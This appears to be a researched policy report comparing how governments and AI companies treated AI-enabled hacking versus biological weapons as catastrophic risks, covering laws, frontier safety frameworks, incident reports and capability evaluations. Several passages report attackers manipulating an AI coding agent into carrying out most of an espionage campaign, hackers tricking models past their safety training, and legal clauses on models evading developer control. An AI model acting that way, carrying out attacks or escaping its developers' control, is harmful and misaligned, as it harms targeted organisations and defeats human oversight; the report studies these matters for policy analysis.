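# Why cyberattacks were not the first route to official concern about AI catastrophe

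## What would it mean for cyberattacks to be the entry point?

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an intrusion into, or disruption of, computer systems in which an AI model does part of the work or speeds it up. From 2023, governments and AI companies counted both these attacks and biological weapons among the serious dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Biological weapons became the standard example of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

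In January 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on hacking, judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that attackers of every type, from state services to unskilled criminals, were already using AI to some degree. Biological attacks, by contrast, have been extremely rare. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that no deliberate use of disease has had a major impact on a conflict, and they called the anticipated danger from AI hypothetical. Yet the biological danger, which remained largely conjectural, did more to alarm governments about AI than cyberattacks, which agencies knew well and could already observe.

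### How a cyberattack proceeds, and where AI helps

Most cyberattacks follow a similar course, whoever the attacker is. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) lists four stages: survey, delivery, breach and "affect". In short, an intruder has to gain access, spread, and produce an effect.

Intruders attacking a hospital first gather what they can about its staff and machines, from social media and from scanning tools that anyone can download. They are looking for a vulnerability, which is usually a software flaw but can also be a default password that nobody changed. They then need an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to break in, and a way to deliver it, often an email attachment. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. They sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds when the NCSC wrote its guide. Once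 a zero-day becomes public, other people build reusable tools around it, which far less skilled intruders can use.

One infected laptop rarely gives intruders what they want. They pose as its owner, use that person's access to reach other machines, and try to take over an administrator's account, from which they can scan the network and capture more of it. Security specialists call this lateral movement. After that, the intruders may copy patient records, redirect payments, wipe computers, or encrypt the disks and demand money for the key (ransomware). The earlier stages look much the same in all these cases, and the harm depends on what the captured machines were used for. For that reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the path from a cyberattack to harm as less direct than the path from a chemical or biological weapon.

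An AI model can help at each point. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Attackers had asked models to research published vulnerabilities, look up a target organisation's staff and make fraudulent emails more persuasive. Once inside a network, some asked for commands to locate administrators' machines, and others asked for help finding sensitive documents in a large store. Much of this resembles what an ordinary IT department asks of the same models.

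Such help is usually called uplift, meaning the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what other tools already give. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers launch more of them, faster. They concluded that the models of early 2025 mainly added speed and scale. They tested only Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the finding was bound to date quickly, but the distinction has lasted. The case for alarm about biology rests on capability uplift, the possibility that a novice could do what only an expert could do before, whereas throughput uplift adds to a problem society already has.

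The NCSC had made a similar forecast stage by stage in 2024. It expected the largest gain in phishing and related deception, among novices who started from a low base, and a useful gain for every group in extracting stolen data. For lateral movement, it expected minimal uplift for skilled attackers and none for novices. If that was right, AI would help more intruders get in and steal data, but would do little to help them turn a foothold into control of a whole organisation. In a follow-up assessment that ran to 2027, the NCSC again expected more intrusions and greater impact from existing techniques, and did not expect AI to create new kinds of attack. The agency's 2024 forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in AI over the next two years, and it warned that a breakthrough could matter a good deal for zero-day exploits.

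As late as February 2026, expert opinion on AI hacking had changed only partly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts with guidance from more than 100 others, covered AI hacking among its emerging risks. Its press release, carried by the Australian news agency AAP, described underground markets selling ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers. But the trade publication TechInformed quoted the report as finding that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people.

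### Misuse, loss of control and catastrophic framing

An AI system can cause harm through misuse, when a person uses it as a tool to do harm, or through loss of control, when it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Hacking can involve either. A cyberattack can be entirely digital, as Chin points out, so AI agents could in theory carry one out with no human involved, whereas a pathogen needs a laboratory and someone to work in it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face as an early case in which strong capabilities and loss of control compounded each other. Before 2026, though, comparisons between hacking and biology were mostly between two kinds of misuse.

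Catastrophic framing means presenting a risk as one of mass death, or of damage a society could not readily absorb, rather than as harm that institutions can manage. The threshold is a matter of choice, and that choice matters more for hacking than for biology. Chin defines a catastrophe as something like several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. A study by researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), set the threshold at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) used money alone, requiring either a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion. An engineered pandemic would meet any of these thresholds, while a cyberattack is much more likely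 to meet the monetary ones.

Even people with a strong interest in raising the alarm about AI tended to describe chemical weapons in terms of deadliness and cyberattacks in terms of financial losses. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, illustrates the chemical danger with an experiment in which a model generated 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, many of them predicted to be deadlier than any existing chemical weapon. It also calls cyberattacks a "critical threat", but illustrates that danger with the $6.9 billion lost to cybercrime in 2021.

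### Three senses of "entry point"

An entry point, in the full sense, is the danger that first leads officials to accept that AI could cause a catastrophe. The term is often used for weaker claims too, and how well cyberattacks fit it depends heavily on which meaning is used.

In the weakest sense, cyberattacks were an entry point if officials listed them as a risk, which they did early. According to a primer on AI safety commitments from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, the US executive order of late 2023 listed "powerful offensive cyber operations" alongside biological and other weapons, and the declaration governments signed at the Bletchley Park AI safety summit that November named cybersecurity and biotechnology together.

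A danger can also *trigger binding safeguards*. A law or a developer's own published policy sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. (A company's own policy binds it only loosely, since outsiders have had little power to enforce it.) Hacking's record on this was uneven. The leading developers' early policies covered it, but Anthropic named biological weapons as its first area of effort, and the Carnegie Endowment primer took chemical and biological weapons as its worked example. The primer also cautions that such commitments suit a small number of discrete catastrophes better than harm that builds up over many smaller incidents. It does not apply this caution to hacking, but cyber harm very often builds up in this way. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 43% of businesses reported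 a breach or attack in the previous twelve months.

In the demanding sense, being the entry point means *persuading officials that AI could be catastrophic*. Warnings about biology did this within about a year, in a sequence that Lentzos and colleagues trace. In spring 2023 OpenAI warned in GPT-4's system card, a document describing the model's risks, that the model could help people without scientific training find and understand hard-to-find information. A few weeks later *Science* reported on an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which undergraduates asked chatbots how someone might obtain a dangerous virus. Within an hour they had a list of four potential pandemic pathogens and some guidance on obtaining them. After further reports, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, repeated the warning ahead of the Bletchley summit, the leaders there echoed it in their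 declaration, and the US order included a plan to investigate it. Officials took up the warning without an attack, or even proof that the chatbots' advice would work. Lentzos and colleagues doubt that the advice would have taken a novice very far, because growing and handling a living organism is harder than finding out about one.

Hacking had no comparable year. The NCSC opened its January 2024 assessment with the Bletchley summit, held two months earlier, and then discussed phishing, ransomware and the shrinking time organisations have to install security fixes. The agency expected AI to make these serious problems worse, but it presented them as problems of resilience. Karnofsky included two cyber capabilities among six that might justify costly precautions, but wrote that the overall case for very high damage was "probably not as strong" as for some of the others. In September 2025, Chin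 still wrote that cyber risks are "not typically regarded as catastrophic", while citing an argument that cyberwarfare should be.

### The period, and five candidate explanations

The period in question runs from 2023, when the biological warning reached heads of government, to March 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in the software beneath critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, hospitals and banking whose failure endangers the public. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, writes in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that the model pushed AI cyber risk to the top of the US AI policy agenda. SecureBio wants governments to prepare for an equivalent shock in biology, so it has some reason to emphasise the effect of Mythos. But it was also conceding that cyber risk had overtaken its own subject, which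 lends the claim some credibility. Even if the claim is right, it does not show that officials were persuaded AI could be catastrophic, since a government can treat a risk as urgent and still regard it as a familiar kind of security problem.

Five explanations for hacking's earlier position are worth testing.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak evidence.** Before 2026 nobody could show an AI model doing the hard parts of a serious attack. | Official alarm rises soon after a convincing demonstration. | Officials saw convincing demonstrations earlier and passed over them, or took alarm at biology on evidence just as thin. |
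| **Limited damage.** Cyberattacks mostly cost money and time, and their victims recover. | The worst attacks on record fall well short of the usual bars for catastrophe. | Specialists can trace a credible route from hacking to mass death or lasting breakdown. |
| **Familiarity.** Decades of hacking, and of dire warnings about it, had dulled the alarm. | Officials treat AI hacking as more of the same, or cite past warnings that came to nothing. | Officials responded to other new cyber threats in these years with undiminished alarm. |
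| **Value to defenders.** The same models help defenders find and fix flaws, which weakened the case for limits. | Governments or companies give defensive use as their reason for not restricting a model. | They restricted biological abilities of similar value to researchers, or restricted hacking abilities without much hesitation. |
| **A crowded field.** Agencies and security firms already dealt with hacking and absorbed the AI version as routine work. | Responsibility went to cyber agencies, which answered with guidance and software fixes. | New AI safety bodies took up hacking early and still failed to raise the alarm. |

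The explanations overlap, and the first, weak evidence, can't explain the contrast alone. In 2023 the public evidence on biology consisted largely of a company's own tests and a classroom exercise, and heads of government still acted on it. The obvious additional factor is the size of the imagined harm, since officials may accept weaker evidence for a possible pandemic than for a wave of ransomware. If so, the first two explanations are the same, and the thing to examine is how much proof officials demanded for each danger.

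April 2026 offers a partial test, because the evidence about what AI models could do improved suddenly while hacking remained familiar, defenders still wanted capable models, and the same cyber agencies remained in place. If officials became alarmed then, none of those three conditions can have been enough to prevent alarm, though each may have raised the amount of evidence it took. A single model release is a small sample, and the answer may also depend on the sense of "entry point". AI's value to defenders affects whether anyone imposes safeguards much more directly than whether officials believe a catastrophe is possible.

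## How did laws and company rules treat cyber next to biology?

Between October 2023 and March 2026, the US government, the countries at the Bletchley summit, two American states and about a dozen AI companies put in writing which dangers from AI they took most seriously. Most named hacking alongside biological weapons. Their treatment of the two differed mainly in the actions they required.

### Washington and Bletchley, autumn 2023

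President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Much of it concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. The definition treated hacking and biology as equals, although the biological example was about helping non-experts and the cyber example was about automation.

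The first reporting duties also treated cyber and biology equally. Companies developing these models had to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the US standards agency, NIST, issued guidance on such tests, the reports had to include any testing a company had done on biological weapons or on finding and exploiting software flaws.

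Biden's reporting rules for AI models were stricter for biology than for cyber. He set the general reporting threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, he set it at 10²³, a thousand times lower. He set no lower threshold for models trained mainly on computer code. The difference may partly reflect model size, since specialised biology models tend to be much smaller than general-purpose ones and the general threshold would probably have missed them.

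The instructions to federal agencies differed more. On biology, Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to report to him on which kinds of AI model might present CBRN risks, and to recommend how to regulate or oversee their training, deployment, publication or use. He commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies. He also told the White House science office to draw up a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which means that firms making genetic sequences to order check both the sequence and the customer before shipping. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require the researchers they fund to buy only from firms following the framework.

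On the cyber side, regulators had to assess how AI might make critical infrastructure more vulnerable, and the Treasury had to publish best practices for financial institutions. Homeland Security had to add AI guidance to its safety guidelines for infrastructure owners, and the government would later take steps to make appropriate parts of those guidelines mandatory. The Pentagon and Homeland Security each had to pilot the use of AI to find and fix flaws in government software. Nearly all of these measures were meant to protect likely targets or give defenders better tools, and nobody had to recommend rules for the models that might help attackers.

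Cloud computing was the exception. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". This was the cyber measure that came closest to controlling AI development. It extended an older campaign against hackers, relying on a national emergency over foreign hacking that dated from April 2015.

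A short passage on government data required officials to write guidelines for identifying federal data whose release could help someone build CBRN weapons or autonomous hacking tools. But when agencies then reviewed their own data, they had to act only on the CBRN dangers.

Officials equally worried about both dangers would still have had more measures to require for biology, so not all of this reflects a ranking of the two. DNA synthesis offers a control point that hacking lacks, because a would-be attacker may need physical material from a limited number of suppliers, whereas anyone with a computer can write an exploit. The missing recommendations on cyber-capable models are harder to explain this way, since a rule on training or releasing a model could apply to either danger.

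Two days after Biden signed the order, governments met at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China. They said they were "especially concerned" about risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and in the next sentence warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration thus linked hacking to catastrophe as closely as it linked biology. But the warning covered the most significant capabilities of frontier models in general, and the signatories promised no action specific to either field, so a government could sign without deciding whether hacking alone could cause a catastrophe.

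President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, he told officials to pick out "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### How California and New York defined a catastrophe

The states wrote the next American definitions, and theirs were more exact. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill known as SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" under the act is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model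 doing one of three things:

- providing "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The biological clause covers a person who uses a model as an adviser, but the cyber clause covers only a model acting largely on its own. Suppose a criminal gang has a model find a flaw in hospital software and write the ransomware, then chooses when to strike, and sixty patients die. On the plain wording of the cyber clause, this is not a catastrophic risk, because people directed the attack. If the gang had killed sixty patients with a pathogen made with a model's expert-level help, it would be a catastrophic risk, even though people directed that attack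 too.

In some attacks, AI and humans share the work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear whether the human share of such a campaign amounts to "meaningful" oversight, because the act does not define the phrase.

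The clause on evading control more naturally describes a model escaping control than a customer abusing it. It might also cover some attacks that people direct, because hackers often have to trick a model into ignoring its safety training, and a lawyer could argue that the tricked model has evaded its developer's control. Early readers of the act took the narrower view. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attaches the oversight condition to cyberattacks, and the explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* condenses the three clauses to "CBRN uplift, autonomous crime, or loss of control".

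The findings that open California's act list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" among the catastrophic risks that advanced AI could pose. Yet the act covers only autonomous hacking, and the legislators gave no reason for this limit. They may have thought it was enough that criminal law already punishes people who hack, but it also punishes people who make biological weapons. Or they may have worried that a broader clause would cover every developer, because coding assistants contribute a little to much modern hacking. But the act already requires a model to have contributed "materially", which should exclude trivial help.

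The size of the harm doesn't explain the gap either. Karnofsky cites an estimate that NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, caused $10 billion in damage. That is ten times California's limit, although some of it might not count as damage to property. Ordinary cybercrime may cause enormous losses each year, but losses spread over thousands of small attacks wouldn't qualify, because the act requires the harm to come from a single incident.

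Much of the act depends on this definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers must explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must follow the framework they have published. They must also send summaries to the state of any such risks from their internal use of models. If they discover harm from a catastrophic risk, they must report it within 15 days. None of these duties clearly covers hacking that people direct, no matter how much an AI model helped.

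New York adopted the same definition. Its governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes changes that brought the law closer to California's, including the same revenue test for deciding which developers count as large.

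The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, the same three clauses, and the same condition that a cyberattack must lack meaningful human oversight. The small differences don't, on balance, give hacking more weight. New York's findings include a warning about catastrophic risks but don't name hacking or any other example. Legislators also excluded a fall in the value of a company's shares from damage, which removes one way a cyberattack might appear to pass $1 billion. On the other hand, developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. New York settled on this narrow treatment of hacking shortly before Anthropic unveiled Mythos.

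Both states let developers decide what level of hacking ability makes a model dangerous, but require them to publish how they define and assess such thresholds. The European Union relies on company documents too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. A company's choice of threshold, once purely voluntary, had therefore gained some legal weight in both the United States and the EU.

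### The companies' thresholds

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit, where developers promised to say at what point a model's risks would become intolerable. Stelling and colleagues found that these frameworks tend to focus on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyberoffence. Hacking was therefore a well-established category, but the companies differed over whether to say how much hacking ability was too much, and what would follow.

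OpenAI went furthest, according to Jackson and colleagues. A 2023 trial version of its policy proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key cyber operations, a rare attempt to put a number on throughput uplift. OpenAI later removed the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

The April 2025 version has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

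Google DeepMind's September 2025 version has a single cyber threshold, which a model crosses when it provides enough uplift in high-impact cyberattacks "for additional expected harm at severe scale". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the same danger as OpenAI's High threshold. But a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's is based on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much more harm is likely to result. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

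Anthropic's case is the most contested. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company expressed concern about models that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive cyberattacks, but wrote that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". Anterola and colleagues conclude that the company had merely postponed the decision. By their account, Anthropic then dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026. It continued to test models for hacking ability, but that policy did not commit it to adding safeguards if the results were bad.

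A month before version 3.0 came out, Jackson and colleagues included the same passage from version 2.2 in their list of industry thresholds, but left out the sentence in which Anthropic deferred the decision. If a capability threshold is a level at which a developer has said it will do something, Anterola and colleagues have the stronger case, because Anthropic had not said what it would do.

Jackson and colleagues state that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but they also note that a separate company document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sorts AI-enabled cyber offences into risk tiers. Anthropic does not explicitly link those tiers to thresholds. So the company still treated hacking as a serious risk, but declined to say in its main safety policy what level of hacking ability would oblige it to act. Two months later, it unveiled the model that made this question urgent.

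xAI is the clearest example of a company with a threshold for CBRN weapons and none for hacking. For cyber misuse it relied on what it called a "basic refusal policy", under which its models should decline harmful requests, and it planned to publish further thresholds later. This was not because xAI thought hacking harmless. Its definition of a catastrophic event covers attacks that cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it names cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure alongside weapons of mass destruction. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia also acknowledged cyber risk without setting a threshold for it, although that alone does not show that they treated biology differently.

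Other developers set specific cyber thresholds. Amazon's is a model that would let someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their use. Magic, a smaller developer, would act if its model reduced an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by 90%. It would also act if a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing would have a substantial chance of breaking such infrastructure. Meta's thresholds include the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network and the discovery of flaws in popular software that would take human experts a month or more to find.

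Most of these thresholds are so high that much of what Britain's cyber agency forecast in 2024, such as more convincing phishing and faster sorting of stolen data, would fall below them. Meta is a partial exception, because one of the outcomes its thresholds cover is widespread economic damage from automated scams. Jackson and colleagues worry that companies have concentrated on new and spectacular attacks, which are unlikely but very damaging, and may miss the gradual strengthening of common ones. Companies seem to have written their cyber thresholds the way they wrote their biological ones, by looking for the single ability that makes a catastrophe possible.

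Jackson and colleagues also criticise vague terms such as "meaningful" and "significant", and comparisons of a new model with existing AI models rather than with a world without them. These criticisms are fair, but they don't help much to explain why hacking lagged behind biology, because the companies were imprecise about danger in general. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against risk-management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

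### Karnofsky's criteria for a good threshold

Companies explained little about how they had chosen their thresholds. Karnofsky made that complaint in December 2024 and tried to set out the reasoning himself. He is not a neutral party, as he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He called the abilities that should trigger costly safeguards "tripwires", and he looked for ones that met five criteria:

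- someone can describe a plausible way in which the ability would harm society;
- reducing the risk could require safeguards that are difficult or expensive;
- without those safeguards, the damage could be very high;
- the description is precise enough to guide the design of the hardest practical test for the ability;
- the ability might emerge relatively soon.

Two of his six tripwires concern hacking. The first is a model that could raise a moderately resourced state's hacking programme to the level of the best intelligence services, especially for disabling critical infrastructure on a large scale or stealing advanced AI models. The second is a model that could dramatically speed up finding or exploiting valuable new vulnerabilities.

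Hacking did well on timing, because Karnofsky thought models might soon be capable of it. Finding vulnerabilities, he wrote, "arguably plays to the strengths of large language models". Hacking was also easy to test, arguably easier than biology. Professional hackers could use a model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part, and then tell them how they got in. The equivalent biological test would have volunteers produce and release a weapon, so researchers have to use harmless substitutes. Strong safeguards might be necessary in both fields, because governments would have reason to steal a model with either ability. But Karnofsky wanted developers to weigh a hacking model's value to defenders before deciding on safeguards.

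He was less sure how a model that found vulnerabilities would lead to serious harm. Software makers might use it to fix their products first, and an attacker needs much more than an exploit to do real damage. He worried that a flood of valuable exploits might overwhelm the people writing the fixes.

The biggest problem with treating cyber like biology was the difference in damage. Karnofsky estimated that significant cyberattacks caused tens of billions of dollars in losses in some years, but many years had no such attack, and the trend appeared to be downward. He thought losses of tens of billions might come every year if powerful exploits became far more common. For biology, he started from the economic cost of COVID-19 and reached an estimate in the trillions.

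He also required that the damage remain high after society had begun to respond. Fraud, he said, might fail this test, since banks would invest in better detection after the first incidents. The same reasoning applies to many kinds of cyberattack, because victims install fixes and change their defences, but it applies less to a pandemic. Stelling and colleagues list AI-enabled biological weapons among the harms that could be irreversible or very large, leaving little opportunity to learn from early mistakes.

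This is the best evidence in these texts that hacking fell behind because its likely damage was smaller, but it is still fairly weak. Karnofsky called his paper a sketch and acknowledged that nobody had yet published an in-depth model of how any of the six threats would unfold. He had also drawn up his list of threats in conversation with company safety teams and the American and British AI safety institutes. His ranking therefore partly reflects what the people setting thresholds already believed, so it is not independent support for their choices.

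The tests for the two fields also differed in who would benefit from AI. Karnofsky's basic biological tripwire involves one person with a college education, some time and some money, while his broader cyber tripwire involves a state hacking programme. By that standard, AI would have to achieve far more in hacking than in biology before anyone had to act, though Karnofsky conceded that less capable hacking models might also pose significant risks.

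### Scoring the texts

The table applies the three senses of "entry point" to the main texts. The last column covers only governments, because a company's policy is weak evidence of what officials believed.

| Text | Listed hacking as a serious risk? | Tied it to binding safeguards? | Accepted that it could be catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14110** (October 2023) | Yes, level with CBRN weapons | Partly: companies had to report test results | Unclear: it referred to "serious risk" |
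| **Bletchley Declaration** (November 2023) | Yes, level with biotechnology | No | Partly: the warning of catastrophe was a general one |
| **California's SB 53** (September 2025) | Yes | Partly: developers must follow their own frameworks | Yes, if no person meaningfully oversees the attack |
| **New York's RAISE Act** (as amended, March 2026) | Yes | Partly, as in California | Yes, on the same condition |
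| **OpenAI**, version 2 (April 2025) | Yes | Yes, at two levels, under its own policy | – |
| **Google DeepMind**, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes, at one level, under its own policy | – |
| **Anthropic**, versions 2.2 and 3.0 (to February 2026) | Yes, then dropped from this policy | No | – |
| **xAI** (2025) | Yes | No threshold, only a refusal policy | – |

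## Was the evidence of AI hacking too weak before 2026?

The simplest explanation for why hacking ranked lower among officials' concerns is that AI models were not yet very good at it. Most of the companies' cyber thresholds required a model to come close to matching an expert working alone, and for most of the period no model came near that. If thin evidence held officials back, they should have grown more concerned as the evidence improved, and asked for similar evidence on biology.

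Evidence on AI hacking came from companies and intelligence agencies, which watched what real attackers did with AI, and from testers, who measured what models could do when directed to attack a system. By 2025 the two kinds of evidence gave quite different impressions, because attackers were slow to use abilities that the tests had already begun to detect.

### What attackers did with AI

The NCSC drew on classified intelligence for its January 2024 assessment, so its moderate conclusions were not due to a lack of inside information. It forecast gains in phishing and data theft but expected AI to help much less with malware and exploits, which would still depend on human expertise. In malware and exploits, it expected minimal uplift for organised criminals and mid-ranking states, and moderate uplift from a low base for novices. Even for the most capable states, it called uplift only a "realistic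 possibility".

The agency's main reason was a shortage of training data. It thought a model could learn to write malware that evades security filters only if someone trained it on high-quality exploits, and that perhaps only the leading states had enough of those. It judged more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025, but allowed that data and expertise might matter less as better models spread.

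Three weeks later OpenAI and Microsoft described how five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had been using OpenAI's models. Most of the requests were mundane. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft thwart state-affiliated attackers' malicious use of AI*, the groups researched companies and security tools, translated technical articles, debugged code, drafted phishing material and tried to understand published vulnerabilities. One group also looked for defence experts in the Asia-Pacific region.

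OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" for hacking, as outside experts had found when they tested GPT-4. Microsoft described "incremental early moves" in an announcement that OODA Loop reprinted in *Microsoft and OpenAI issue a stark report and a 10m bounty* (2024). Both companies had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, and they could describe only the groups they had caught. But the NCSC, which sold no AI models, had reached much the same view.

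Expert opinion had changed little by July 2025, when the Federation of American Scientists (a policy research group) and the Future of Life Institute held a meeting of about fifty specialists in Washington. The organisers' summary, in the Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), records broad agreement that attackers' use of AI had been "incremental, not transformative".

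The participants' reasoning counts against the weak-evidence explanation. They thought attackers had been slow to adopt AI because phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws still paid well, and they ruled out technical barriers as the cause. One remarked that criminals had no reason to build new tools while the old ones worked. The experts were therefore mostly describing attackers' incentives, and the scarcity of AI attacks was poor evidence of what the models could do. They noted that AI agents already succeeded half the time at software tasks of about an hour, and warned against mistaking this limit for safety.

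Looking only for attacks that AI carried out by itself would also miss some lucrative cases. North Korean operatives have used AI to get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how a group known as Jasper Sleet used AI to create fake personas, disguise faces in video interviews and help with the coding for three or four jobs at once. CSIS links such operations to about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, although it is hard to know how much of that depended on AI. An official reading about the scheme would see serious fraud and espionage, but little sign of a coming catastrophe.

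The most striking case was the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, two months after it first noticed suspicious activity on its service. The attackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into doing most of the work, from scouting the targets to preparing stolen data for removal. In *Anthropic* (2025), the trade outlet SecureWorld reported about 30 targets, including technology and financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic connected the campaign to an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. It had recently announced this inflection point based partly on tests in which models' cyber abilities doubled in six months.

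There is good reason to be cautious about this case, because Anthropic was describing the misuse of its own product and outsiders had to rely largely on its account of what the model had done. The headline figure, that AI did 80–90% of the work, measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. A model that runs thousands of routine scans while a person makes a few crucial decisions could easily reach 90%. A list of 30 targets does not show how many the attackers got into, or whether a skilled team without AI would have done as well.

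The *International AI Safety Report* seems to have taken a middle view. Its 2025 edition discussed AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms, according to the newsletter writer foxphilip in *5 Takes on Mythos*, while the February 2026 edition cited real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by states. The 2026 edition's view that long attacks still needed people was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it held for only about two months.

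### What the tests measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". In early 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner challenges, and no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

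To compare models over time, AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and estimated the times for the rest. It runs every model under the same cap on how much text it may process. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

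AISI estimates how fast the horizon is growing by fitting an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each point in time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. These estimates come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which compares them with figures from METR, a non-profit that measures AI performance on software work more generally. METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

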